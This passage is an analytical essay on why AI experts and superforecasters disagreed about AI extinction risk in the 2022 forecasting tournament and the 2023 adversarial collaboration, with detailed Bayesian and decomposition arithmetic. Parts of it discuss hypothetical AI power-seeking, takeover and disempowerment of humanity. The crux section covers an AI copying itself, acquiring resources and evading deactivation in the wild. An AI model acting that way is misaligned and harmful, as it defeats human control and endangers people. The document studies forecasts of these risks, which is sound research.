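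The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. A piece of shared evidence may move people further apart, even if they follow this rule and share all their evidence. Suppose an expert puts the probability that AI will cause extinction at 3% (odds of about 1 to 32) and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38% (about 1 to 262). Both then learn something that they agree is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The expert goes up to about 8.5% and the superforecaster to about 1.1%. Both have applied the rule correctly, but the difference between them has grown from 2.6 percentage points to 7.4.

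Enough evidence would bring such people together despite their different starting points. After ten independent pieces as strong as that one, both would be above 99%. In 2022 nobody had nearly this much evidence about extinction, and the two sides often disagreed about what the evidence meant. One person might see a new language model as strong evidence that AGI was approaching, while another saw more hype. If they disagree about the likelihood ratio, the same model can move their forecasts in opposite directions.

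If the shared evidence is mildly reassuring instead, both estimates fall and the difference in percentage points shrinks, which is the pattern McCluskey described. Some of the convergence he saw could have come from everyone hearing the same arguments against extinction, without either group trusting the other more.

Other people's forecasts are also evidence, and the Bayesian case for agreement is stronger here. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior must agree once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, even if they never exchange their reasons. The proof depends on the shared prior and on each being certain that the other reasons correctly.

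Real forecasters can learn from one another without meeting that standard. An AI expert and a superforecaster who considered each other equally good judges might have moved from 3% and 0.38% to the midpoint, which is about 1.1% when measured by the ratio of their odds. By the later stages participants could see one another's numbers, so they could have done this without being persuaded by any argument. But the groups stayed far apart, which suggests that most people did not regard the other side as equally good judges of this question.

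### Searching for confirmation

Karger and colleagues suggest in the journal article that participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention and took shortcuts. The shortcut they describe is looking for confirming evidence on questions where no result could soon prove the forecaster wrong, and they also use it to explain the extreme long-range forecasts of strong AI-risk proponents. A forecaster who ignores unwelcome evidence about next year's inflation gets a bad score next year, but one who does the same with extinction by 2100 will probably never get that feedback.

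If the groups converged little because feedback was far off, they should have converged more on questions that would resolve sooner. McCluskey noted that forecasts of computing costs converged more than most of the other AI forecasts, which fits this explanation. But a fair comparison is hard because the groups had little disagreement to resolve on many short-run questions, including the three tests of AI ability.

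The superforecasters' growing scepticism also fits the theory, because people who notice mainly the evidence on their own side should become more confident. But a superforecaster who had assumed that AI experts had a powerful argument, and then found the experts' best one weak, would also have a good reason to lower their estimate. The AI experts' movement is harder to explain this way, because they lowered their estimates towards those of the people who disagreed with them. People looking only for confirmation would not be expected to do that.

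The theory is also hard to distinguish from rival explanations. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by someone who studied biases in intelligence analysis for a US government programme, traces confirmation bias to several partly rational causes, including differing prior beliefs and the discounting of evidence. Someone who thinks a claim very unlikely will check an argument for it more closely than an argument against it, and so will find more of its flaws. The flaws may be real, and finding them may improve the person's understanding of the argument, but the person will still end up more confident in their original view.

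### Was the debate simply poor?

Several participants blamed the discussion. McCluskey thought it was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged people to look at more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also found the website cumbersome, with new comments scattered over many pages. Another participant said that only about a third of their group joined in, and that the discussion was barely better than ordinary arguments on the internet.

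One sceptic, who thought the AI-concerned participants were mistaken, agreed with McCluskey that the format couldn't examine particular disputes in enough depth. The sceptic thought this mattered little where people differed by degrees but a great deal on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. These are individual memories from a handful of teams, and people who write about a tournament afterwards may be unusually disappointed with it. Still, people on opposite sides of the AI dispute made the same criticism.

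Participants also put in less effort as the tournament went on. One recalled that everyone had been working on it for months by the time superforecasters and experts met, and that the later stages did not require participants to post in the forum. Many of the experts had left by then. The most important stage for testing persuasion therefore came when participants were most tired of the tournament.

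But low effort doesn't explain why the most active participants changed so little. Perhaps they were active because they already had strong opinions, which would also make them the hardest to persuade. McCluskey's experience suggests that the groups didn't just need more time. He says they reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, and that when he read other teams' summaries near the end, he rarely found anything important that his team had missed.

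Alexander was more hopeful about longer discussion. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb an unfamiliar argument about AI in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt at persuasion in 2023. Participants had 25 to 100 hours for AI alone, and the two sides still ended up very far apart. The poor format in 2022 probably kept some people from changing their minds, but it doesn't look like the main obstacle.

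### Incentives, priors and trust

The payments gave people little reason to revise their own long-run forecasts, since a sceptic could earn money by understanding why the experts were worried without being persuaded. There were bonuses for persuasive writing, but McCluskey said he gave them little attention.

Reputation wasn't much of a motive either. Alexander pointed out that if humanity survives until 2100, nobody will learn much about who was right. The experts put the probability of survival at 97% and the superforecasters put it at 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Weak incentives can explain why people didn't work harder to correct their opinions, but not why the superforecasters started out so much more sceptical or became more so.

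Different priors explain more of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts of risk were highly correlated across topics, with people who gave higher estimates for AI also tending to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is, and an argument about language models would do little to change a person's mind about that. The correlation could also arise because some people are more willing than others to give very small probabilities, in which case a better argument about AI would still leave most of the gap in place.

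Participants' memories fit this explanation. One who dropped out early remembered how tedious it was to reword the same general scepticism about existential risk for each question. Another recalled a teammate who thought that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world, a belief that evidence about AI would not have changed. McCluskey had a milder version of this problem with the many superforecasters who remembered earlier disappointments with AI, and technologies such as the internet that had affected economic growth less than people predicted. They thought the newest systems were more hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did have one success, with a person who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey referred him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the person came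 to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the person had other, similar doubts that they never discussed.

The participants also had little trust in the other side's expertise. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning. The sceptic who criticised the format thought the worried participants had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had ignored serious criticism of their views. One team's rationale recommended giving less weight to people who expected AGI soon, partly because the field had no real experts. If each side thinks the other is poorly informed, neither has much reason to move towards the other's forecasts, even if it listens carefully.

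People did defer on subjects they felt they didn't know well. A biology specialist tried to convince superforecasters about engineered pathogens and failed, partly because the tournament restricted discussion of dangerous information. On AI, the specialist reported just going along with what everyone else was predicting. Such deference makes forecasts more alike without persuading anyone, which is another reason to be careful with the figures for "all experts".

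Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After seeing how much lower both groups' forecasts were, he reduced his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He wrote that he would have reduced it further if McCluskey's account hadn't left him so unimpressed with the arguments behind the forecasts.

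## The follow-up survey of late 2022: how much of the risk gap comes from timelines

In a follow-up survey from November 2022 to February 2023, FRI asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by a particular date, which it had not asked during the tournament. These conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much of the risk gap would remain if superforecasters and AI experts agreed about when AGI would arrive.

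Seventy-eight superforecasters and 59 experts responded, and 23 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants answered alone, and FRI offered no reward for accuracy. ChatGPT came out while the survey was running, so only some participants had probably tried it before they answered. This timing may not have mattered much. Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that FRI went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 was also out, and that most of them did not want to change their minds.

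The survey used two definitions of very advanced AI. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply as that would. Transformative AI (TAI) meant that world GDP in some year exceeds 115% of the highest earlier yearly figure. Comparing each year with the previous peak means that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Hadshar gives these medians:

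| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The median forecast of all 59 experts was 25% for AGI by 2070 and 16% for TAI, so the AI specialists were, if anything, slightly more doubtful than the experts in other fields.

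### Splitting the gap

The probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and that humanity is extinct by 2100 is the product of two of these numbers:

P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070)

This is 0.13 × 0.01 = 0.13% for superforecasters and 0.20 × 0.06 = 1.2% for AI experts. The superforecasters' product would have risen only to 0.2% if they had accepted the experts' forecast for AGI and kept everything else, but to 0.78% if they had kept their own forecast for AGI and accepted the experts' view of what would follow.

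The experts' product is about 9.2 times the superforecasters'. A factor of 1.54 comes from timelines (20% ÷ 13%) and a factor of 6 from the risk once AGI exists. Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to give each factor a share:

ln 1.54 ÷ ln 9.2 = 0.43 ÷ 2.22 ≈ 19%

Timelines therefore make up about 19% of the gap, and the risk given AGI makes up the other 81%. In percentage points, the split would depend on which forecast is changed first. Changing the AGI forecast first closes about 7% of the gap, while changing it second closes 39%.

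With TAI in place of AGI, the products are 0.038% and 0.45%, a ratio of about 12. Timelines contribute a factor of 3.9 and the conditional risk a factor of 3, so timelines account for about 56% of the gap.

### Why AGI and TAI give different answers

Superforecasters thought AGI was more than three times as likely as TAI by 2070, while AI experts thought it was only a third more likely. The typical superforecaster apparently believed that machines could do all human work without making the world economy grow by 15% in a year. Someone might believe this because power stations and factories take years to build, or because laws and habits change slowly. Such a person could expect AGI in the same year as a typical AI expert and still think TAI very unlikely. Some of the 56% attributed to timelines is therefore a disagreement about economics rather than about when AGI will arrive.

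The AI experts' conditional forecasts also changed with the definition, from 6% given AGI to 3% given TAI. One possible reason is that a year of record growth couldn't happen if an AI killed everyone first, so a world that reaches TAI has already survived some of the danger. But if every world with TAI by 2070 also has AGI by then, the experts' medians imply an oddly high 15% chance of extinction in the worlds that have AGI without TAI: (1.2% − 0.45%) ÷ (20% − 15%). The experts may have believed that, or they may have answered two similar questions quickly.

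The 56% resembles McCluskey's guess, in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that differing views of AI's power explained about half of the disagreement. But he meant disagreement about AI's impact in general, which is a broader question than extinction. How powerful AI becomes is also a broader question than when it arrives. TAI, which measures what AI does to the economy, comes closer to what he had in mind than AGI does. (McCluskey himself thought that 15% growth would require somewhat less than AGI, the reverse of the superforecasters' view.)

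Alexander put even less weight on dates. He pointed out that most participants already expected AGI by 2100, and argued that they mainly disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. On the Bostrom question, the AI experts' forecast for 2100 was 1.16 times the superforecasters', a factor that makes up 7% of the eightfold gap in AI extinction risk by 2100. This share understates the role of timing, because an AGI that arrives in 2099 would have little time to cause extinction by 2100. Alexander also guessed that the forecasters would split about evenly on whether superintelligence would follow AGI. If so, some of the disagreement about danger is about how far AI will advance beyond human level.

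### What the products leave out

Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 10%, 20% and 60%, and the chance of extinction given AGI at 10%, 0.1% and 1%, respectively. The medians are 20% and 1%, which multiply to 0.2%. But the forecasters' individual products are 1%, 0.02% and 0.6%, so the median product is 0.6%, three times the 0.2% from multiplying the medians.

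The better method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, but outsiders can't do this with the data that the Forecasting Research Institute has published for replication. The file list of its *xpt-lib* includes the tournament forecasts and the separate surveys of the public, but no answers from the follow-up survey.

The products also omit some routes to extinction. AGI might arrive in 2080 and cause extinction by 2100, or an AI that falls short of AGI might cause it. Among survey respondents, the tournament medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. Both are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for all participants, so the people who skipped the survey were probably more worried on average. The AGI products are about 60% of the respondents' medians for both groups. The TAI products are only 17% for superforecasters and 23%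 for AI experts, so most of the risk these respondents saw lay outside the scenario in which TAI arrives by 2070. For this reason, the 19% figure deserves more weight than the 56%.

### Did AGI quadruple the superforecasters' estimate?

The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar also cited the survey as showing that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast of AI extinction by 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assume that AGI or TAI arrives by 2070. The working paper, as Alexander quotes it, started instead from the 0.38% median for all superforecasters, which gives a factor of 2.6. Using 0.225% is fairer because it compares the same people, though a reader commenting on Hadshar's post noted that 1% is a much rounder number than 0.225%.

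The difference in wording is a bigger problem. In the tournament, participants forecast extinction caused by AI, with a threshold of 5,000 survivors. In the survey, they assumed that AGI had arisen by 2070 and gave "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 or 2200. The question did not mention a cause. Hadshar notes that the definitions of extinction were "slightly different" but still labels the survey answers as AI extinction risk.

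Read literally, the survey question covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported tournament medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the survey's answers given AGI by 2070. (The 6% may describe experts in general and not just AI experts.) On the literal reading, assuming AGI by 2070 did not change either group's median forecast of extinction.

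If participants took the question to be about extinction caused by AI, the survey implies a large effect. The superforecasters' 0.225% is an average of the risk with AGI by 2070 and the risk without it, weighted by the probability of each:

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × (risk without AGI by 2070)

The risk without AGI by 2070 works out to about 0.11%, so AGI by 2070 would make AI extinction about nine times as likely. The same calculation for AI experts gives 1% without AGI and 6% with it.

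This second reading seems more likely, because people who have just been told to assume AGI will probably think about AI. The experts' answer given TAI also supports it. If they meant extinction from any cause, assuming TAI halved their estimate from 6% to 3%. That is possible if great wealth protects humanity from other disasters, but it would be a surprising view for people worried about AI. Still, the medians don't show how each person read the question, and the claim of a quadrupling depends on how they read it.

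The decomposition depends much less on how people read the question. If everyone read it literally, subtracting each group's risk from other causes, using the tournament medians, leaves an AI risk given AGI of about 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The share of the gap that comes from timelines then falls only from 19% to 17%.

### Could delay alone produce the gap?

If the groups disagreed only about when advanced AI will arrive, their forecasts should converge for later deadlines, which give even late AI time to cause harm. The tournament forecasts do converge. AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times as likely as superforecasters did, but the ratio was 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. For AI catastrophe, the ratio fell from 35 for 2030 to 7 for 2050, but only to 6 for 2100.

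A stricter test assumes that superforecasters share the AI experts' view of the risk but expect every event a fixed number of years later. AI experts gave extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030 and a 1.1% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 0.03% chance by 2050, a level that a straight line between the experts' two forecasts reaches in about 2030. A delay of about 20 years would therefore explain the gap for 2050, and the two groups' forecasts on the tournament's timeline questions were 14 to 22 years apart.

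The test fails for 2100, because the same line reaches the superforecasters' 0.38% in about 2037, which would require a delay of 63 years. With a 22-year delay, superforecasters would have given about 2.2% for 2100, the AI experts' forecast for 2078. On the same logarithmic scale as before, a 22-year delay accounts for about 16% of the gap in AI extinction risk by 2100, and a 14-year delay accounts for 9%. These figures are close to the 19%, although they come from the tournament's own forecasts and don't use the survey's conditional question.

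Even for 2050, later timelines may be the wrong explanation for the gap in extinction risk. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' forecast for that year was a little under half of the AI experts', but the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction differed 37-fold. Superforecasters must also have thought that AGI was much less likely to cause extinction soon after it arrived than the experts did.

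The survey's forecasts for 2200 suggest that much of the gap came from how soon after AGI each group expected extinction. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters tripled their estimate of extinction risk when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, while AI experts raised theirs only from 6% to 7%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell from 6 to 2.3. AI experts seem to have expected any extinction to follow AGI within a few decades, while superforecasters thought it would more often take longer. The date of AGI accounts for 19% of the gap, and the time from AGI to extinction, if that also counts as a disagreement about timing, accounts for another 42%. The rest, a little under 40%, is disagreement about whether extinction would happen by 2200.

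Some of the superforecasters' extra two percentage points may come from risks other than AI, since another century also allows for more wars and pandemics. But very long horizons seem to bring sceptics closer to people who are more worried about AI. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

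### Inconsistent answers about timelines

All of this takes the forecasts of AGI and TAI at face value, and many of them contradict one another. Hadshar lists the contradictions.

The clearest inconsistency concerns TAI. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, but elsewhere in the same survey they gave a 3% chance that world GDP would pass the same 115% threshold by 2100. The 2100 probability should be at least as high, since it allows thirty more years. The AI experts' answers were much less consistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. For all experts, the figures were 16% and 10%. Most of the experts probably didn't notice that the two questions described the same event.

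The survey also asked how strongly people agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. Among experts the figures were 61% and 36%. Two extra years can't account for differences this large. Some people may agree with a statement because it sounds plausible, even when they think it is probably false.

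The survey forecasts also conflict with those from the tournament. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later took the survey expected advanced AI by 2060 and gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AI experts gave 46% on the Bostrom question for 2050 and then 20% for AGI by 2070, although only five of them had answered the Bostrom question. ChatGPT is an unlikely cause, since an impressive new chatbot should have led people to expect AGI sooner. Definitions explain some of the change, because an AI could pass the four tests in the advanced AI question and still be unable to run a farm or a hospital. Bostrom might also call something AGI before it could replace all human labour.

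These contradictions have little effect on the 19% figure. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts on the Bostrom question gives about 42% for superforecasters and 62% for AI experts by 2070. Both are roughly three times the survey's forecasts, but the ratio between the groups is still about 1.5, and timelines account for 18% of the risk gap. The products rise to 0.42% and 3.7%, closer to the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction than the survey's own products were.

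The TAI figure changes a lot when it is recalculated with other forecasts of the same economic event. Timelines account for 56% of the risk gap using the survey's forecasts of TAI by 2070, but only 32% using its forecasts of growth by 2100. The share is 67% using the tournament's forecasts of growth by 2100, which were 2.75% for superforecasters and 25% for the five AI experts who answered.

### The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument

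Another group of superforecasters estimated the risk from AI one step at a time. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had written a report arguing that AI systems that seek power pose a danger. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research project, to have superforecasters review it. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's forecasts on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. They made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares their median estimates with his own.

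The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or governments can build and afford highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
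| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 1% |

These superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the necessary AI would exist by 2070, and they were more pessimistic about making it safe. Their overall forecast was still a fifth of his, largely because they expected people to contain the damage. They gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human control. If one multiplies the premises' probabilities and divides the gap with Carlsmith among them on a logarithmic scale, this premise accounts for about 65% of the gap, while the premise about timelines slightly narrows it.

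Carlsmith considered the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, largely a matter of ethics, and gave this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters on it.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast of 1%. The difference could come from multiplying medians or from what Carlsmith calls the "multiple stage fallacy". When people judge a late step in an argument, they may not fully imagine that all the earlier steps have come true. If AI had seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that AI was strong and human defences were weak, so the next step should look more likely than it did at the start. People may also avoid probabilities near 100%, and six cautious answers multiply to a very small number. Any forecaster in the tournament who broke extinction into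 stages could have made the same mistakes.

Good Judgment's superforecasters also directly estimated a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4%, more than twice the forecast from the chain of premises. The two figures are compatible because the chain stops at 2070, and most of the danger might come later.

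In FRI's survey, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. The two panels of superforecasters differed by a factor of three on AGI, while superforecasters and AI experts within the survey differed by a factor of only 1.5. However, the two panels were given different dates and definitions, and the Good Judgment panel answered after the release of GPT-4. Timelines have moved further since then. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by June 2026 the median expert in a later FRI panel expected AGI by 2050. But agreement on timelines would leave most of the original gap in extinction risk. If both groups in the 2022 survey had been certain of AGI by 2070 and kept their conditional forecasts, AI experts would still have thought extinction by 2100 six times as likely as superforecasters did.

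Forecasters with good records can also agree on timelines and disagree sharply about danger. Samotsvety Forecasting, a small group whose members mostly built their records on public forecasting sites, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73%, almost the same as the tournament superforecasters' 74.8% on the Bostrom question. But its 11 forecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070, with individual answers ranging from 4% to 98%. The group acknowledges that it leans towards effective altruism. Among the five members who had not been deeply involved in that movement before they joined, the figure was 23%, still almost four times the Good Judgment panel's 6%.

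## The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again to find out why people disagreed so strongly about AI. The tournament had barely changed either side's views, which its critics blamed on crowded discussions and participants' brief exposure to the arguments. FRI recruited just 22 people for the new project and had them discuss only AI. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

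Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven participants were "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had argued their forecasts well. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were either AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. It found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searching more widely.

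"Existential catastrophe" here meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two sides argued on an online forum over eight weeks, and each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every fortnight. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

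### Small changes, few of them due to the arguments

The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI since GPT-4's release that March. One of these three was the group's median forecaster, who went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Had that person stayed at 25%, the group's median would have stayed there too. The fall in the median therefore isn't evidence either way about whether the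 sceptics' arguments worked.

Discussion changed some individual forecasts. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum had made it seem more plausible that an AI could take over without killing everyone. A sceptic with one of the lowest forecasts said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance they would change it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then concluded that it must already be too low and raised it. Another sceptic doubled their forecast simply because most people's were higher.

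### Did the two sides understand each other?

FRI's first hypothesis was that people disagreed because they hadn't engaged enough with the other side. To test this, it asked participants at the end to list the best arguments for each view. The two groups' lists were fairly similar. Both groups said the sceptics' main arguments were the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence. They also both listed the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals as reasons for concern.

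The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out one claim from the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The sceptics could repeat the other side's claims about AI but seem to have missed how that side framed the problem.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the first hypothesis in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the sceptics had preparatory reading arguing for concern, while the concerned participants had no comparable reading list and put in less than half as much time. More engagement from the concerned participants might have changed their forecasts, though the sceptics' forecasts changed little after 80 hours.

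It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to leave beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that beliefs had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### How to measure a crux

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would settle much of the argument by 2030, which FRI called cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of ten minutes or less. It asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more questions, some of which repeated a quick question in more depth.

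A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way, and the answer has to matter. FRI combined the two in a measure called the value of information, the amount a person expects to learn about the final question from the answer to the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if this doesn't happen follows from the other numbers, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%:

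(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

Alice would therefore go up by 8 points or down by 4.3, an average change of about 5.6 points. FRI used a logarithmic measure instead of points, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can be more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Its published values match the expected fall in entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a probability *p*, this is:

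H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀ (1 − p)

Alice's uncertainty is now H(20%) = 0.2173. Once the crux resolves, it will on average be 0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%) = 0.2128. That is a reduction of 0.0045, about 2% of what she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This makes the crux about as informative as the concerned group's better ones.

Many plausible questions had no value. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but estimated the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened.

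### The best crux would close about 5% of the gap

New information doesn't necessarily bring two people closer to agreement, so FRI also calculated how much each crux would reduce the disagreement between each sceptic and each concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. The best crux was whether METR or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This crux was the strongest for 49 of the pairs.

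FRI's worked example is the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 points apart. A positive finding would push them to about 30.3 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Without one, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. To weight the two cases, FRI took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives the finding a 22.17% chance:

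0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The crux would therefore close about one point of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Either way, around 95% of the disagreement would remain.

Even this small reduction assumes that the probability of the finding is midway between Yael's and Blake's forecasts. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect their own forecasts to fall on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The groups would converge mainly because the concerned participants lowered their forecasts after the dangerous abilities failed to appear, which only the sceptics think is very likely.

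Very low forecasts guarantee that most of the concerned experts' favourite questions will look unimportant in expectation to the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to a finding that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a positive METR finding, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

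Participants may also not all have had the same event in mind. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether evading deactivation meant renting space from several cloud providers, so that new copies could replace any that were shut down, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. The concerned participants disagreed even about whether a positive finding should raise or lower their forecasts. One would have gone from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only an AI that was already safe would openly demonstrate such abilities.

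### Why forecasts of AI progress were weak cruxes

If the groups disagreed about risk because one expected faster progress, news of faster progress should have mattered to them, but it mostly didn't. The table gives each group's median probability that each event would happen by 2030. It also gives how much the median member would learn about the risk from finding out whether the event happened, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing the eventual outcome for certain.

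| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Information: concerned | Information: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
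| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| AI writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The sceptics thought the milestones in coding and mathematics were more likely than the concerned group did, but reaching either milestone would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate of the risk. Participants also saw little connection between the risk and American economic growth, and some pointed out that growth had reached 4% in the late 1990s without AI.

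Capabilities mattered more when they suggested that people might lose control of AI. The second-best crux for bringing the groups together was whether the computation needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) didn't ask what people would think if several of these events happened together, so its results don't show how the cruxes' effects would combine. If two events would each raise a forecaster's estimate from 1% to 3%, both together might raise it to nearly 9% if they are independent evidence, or leave it at 3% if the second only repeats the first. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a companion project by FRI, used a method better suited to such combinations. A conditional tree starts with one question and branches according to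 the answer, so each later forecast assumes the earlier answers on its branch. FRI used forecasts from AI experts to look for the tree that would be most informative about AI risk, and some of the experts' questions were also candidate cruxes in the collaboration.

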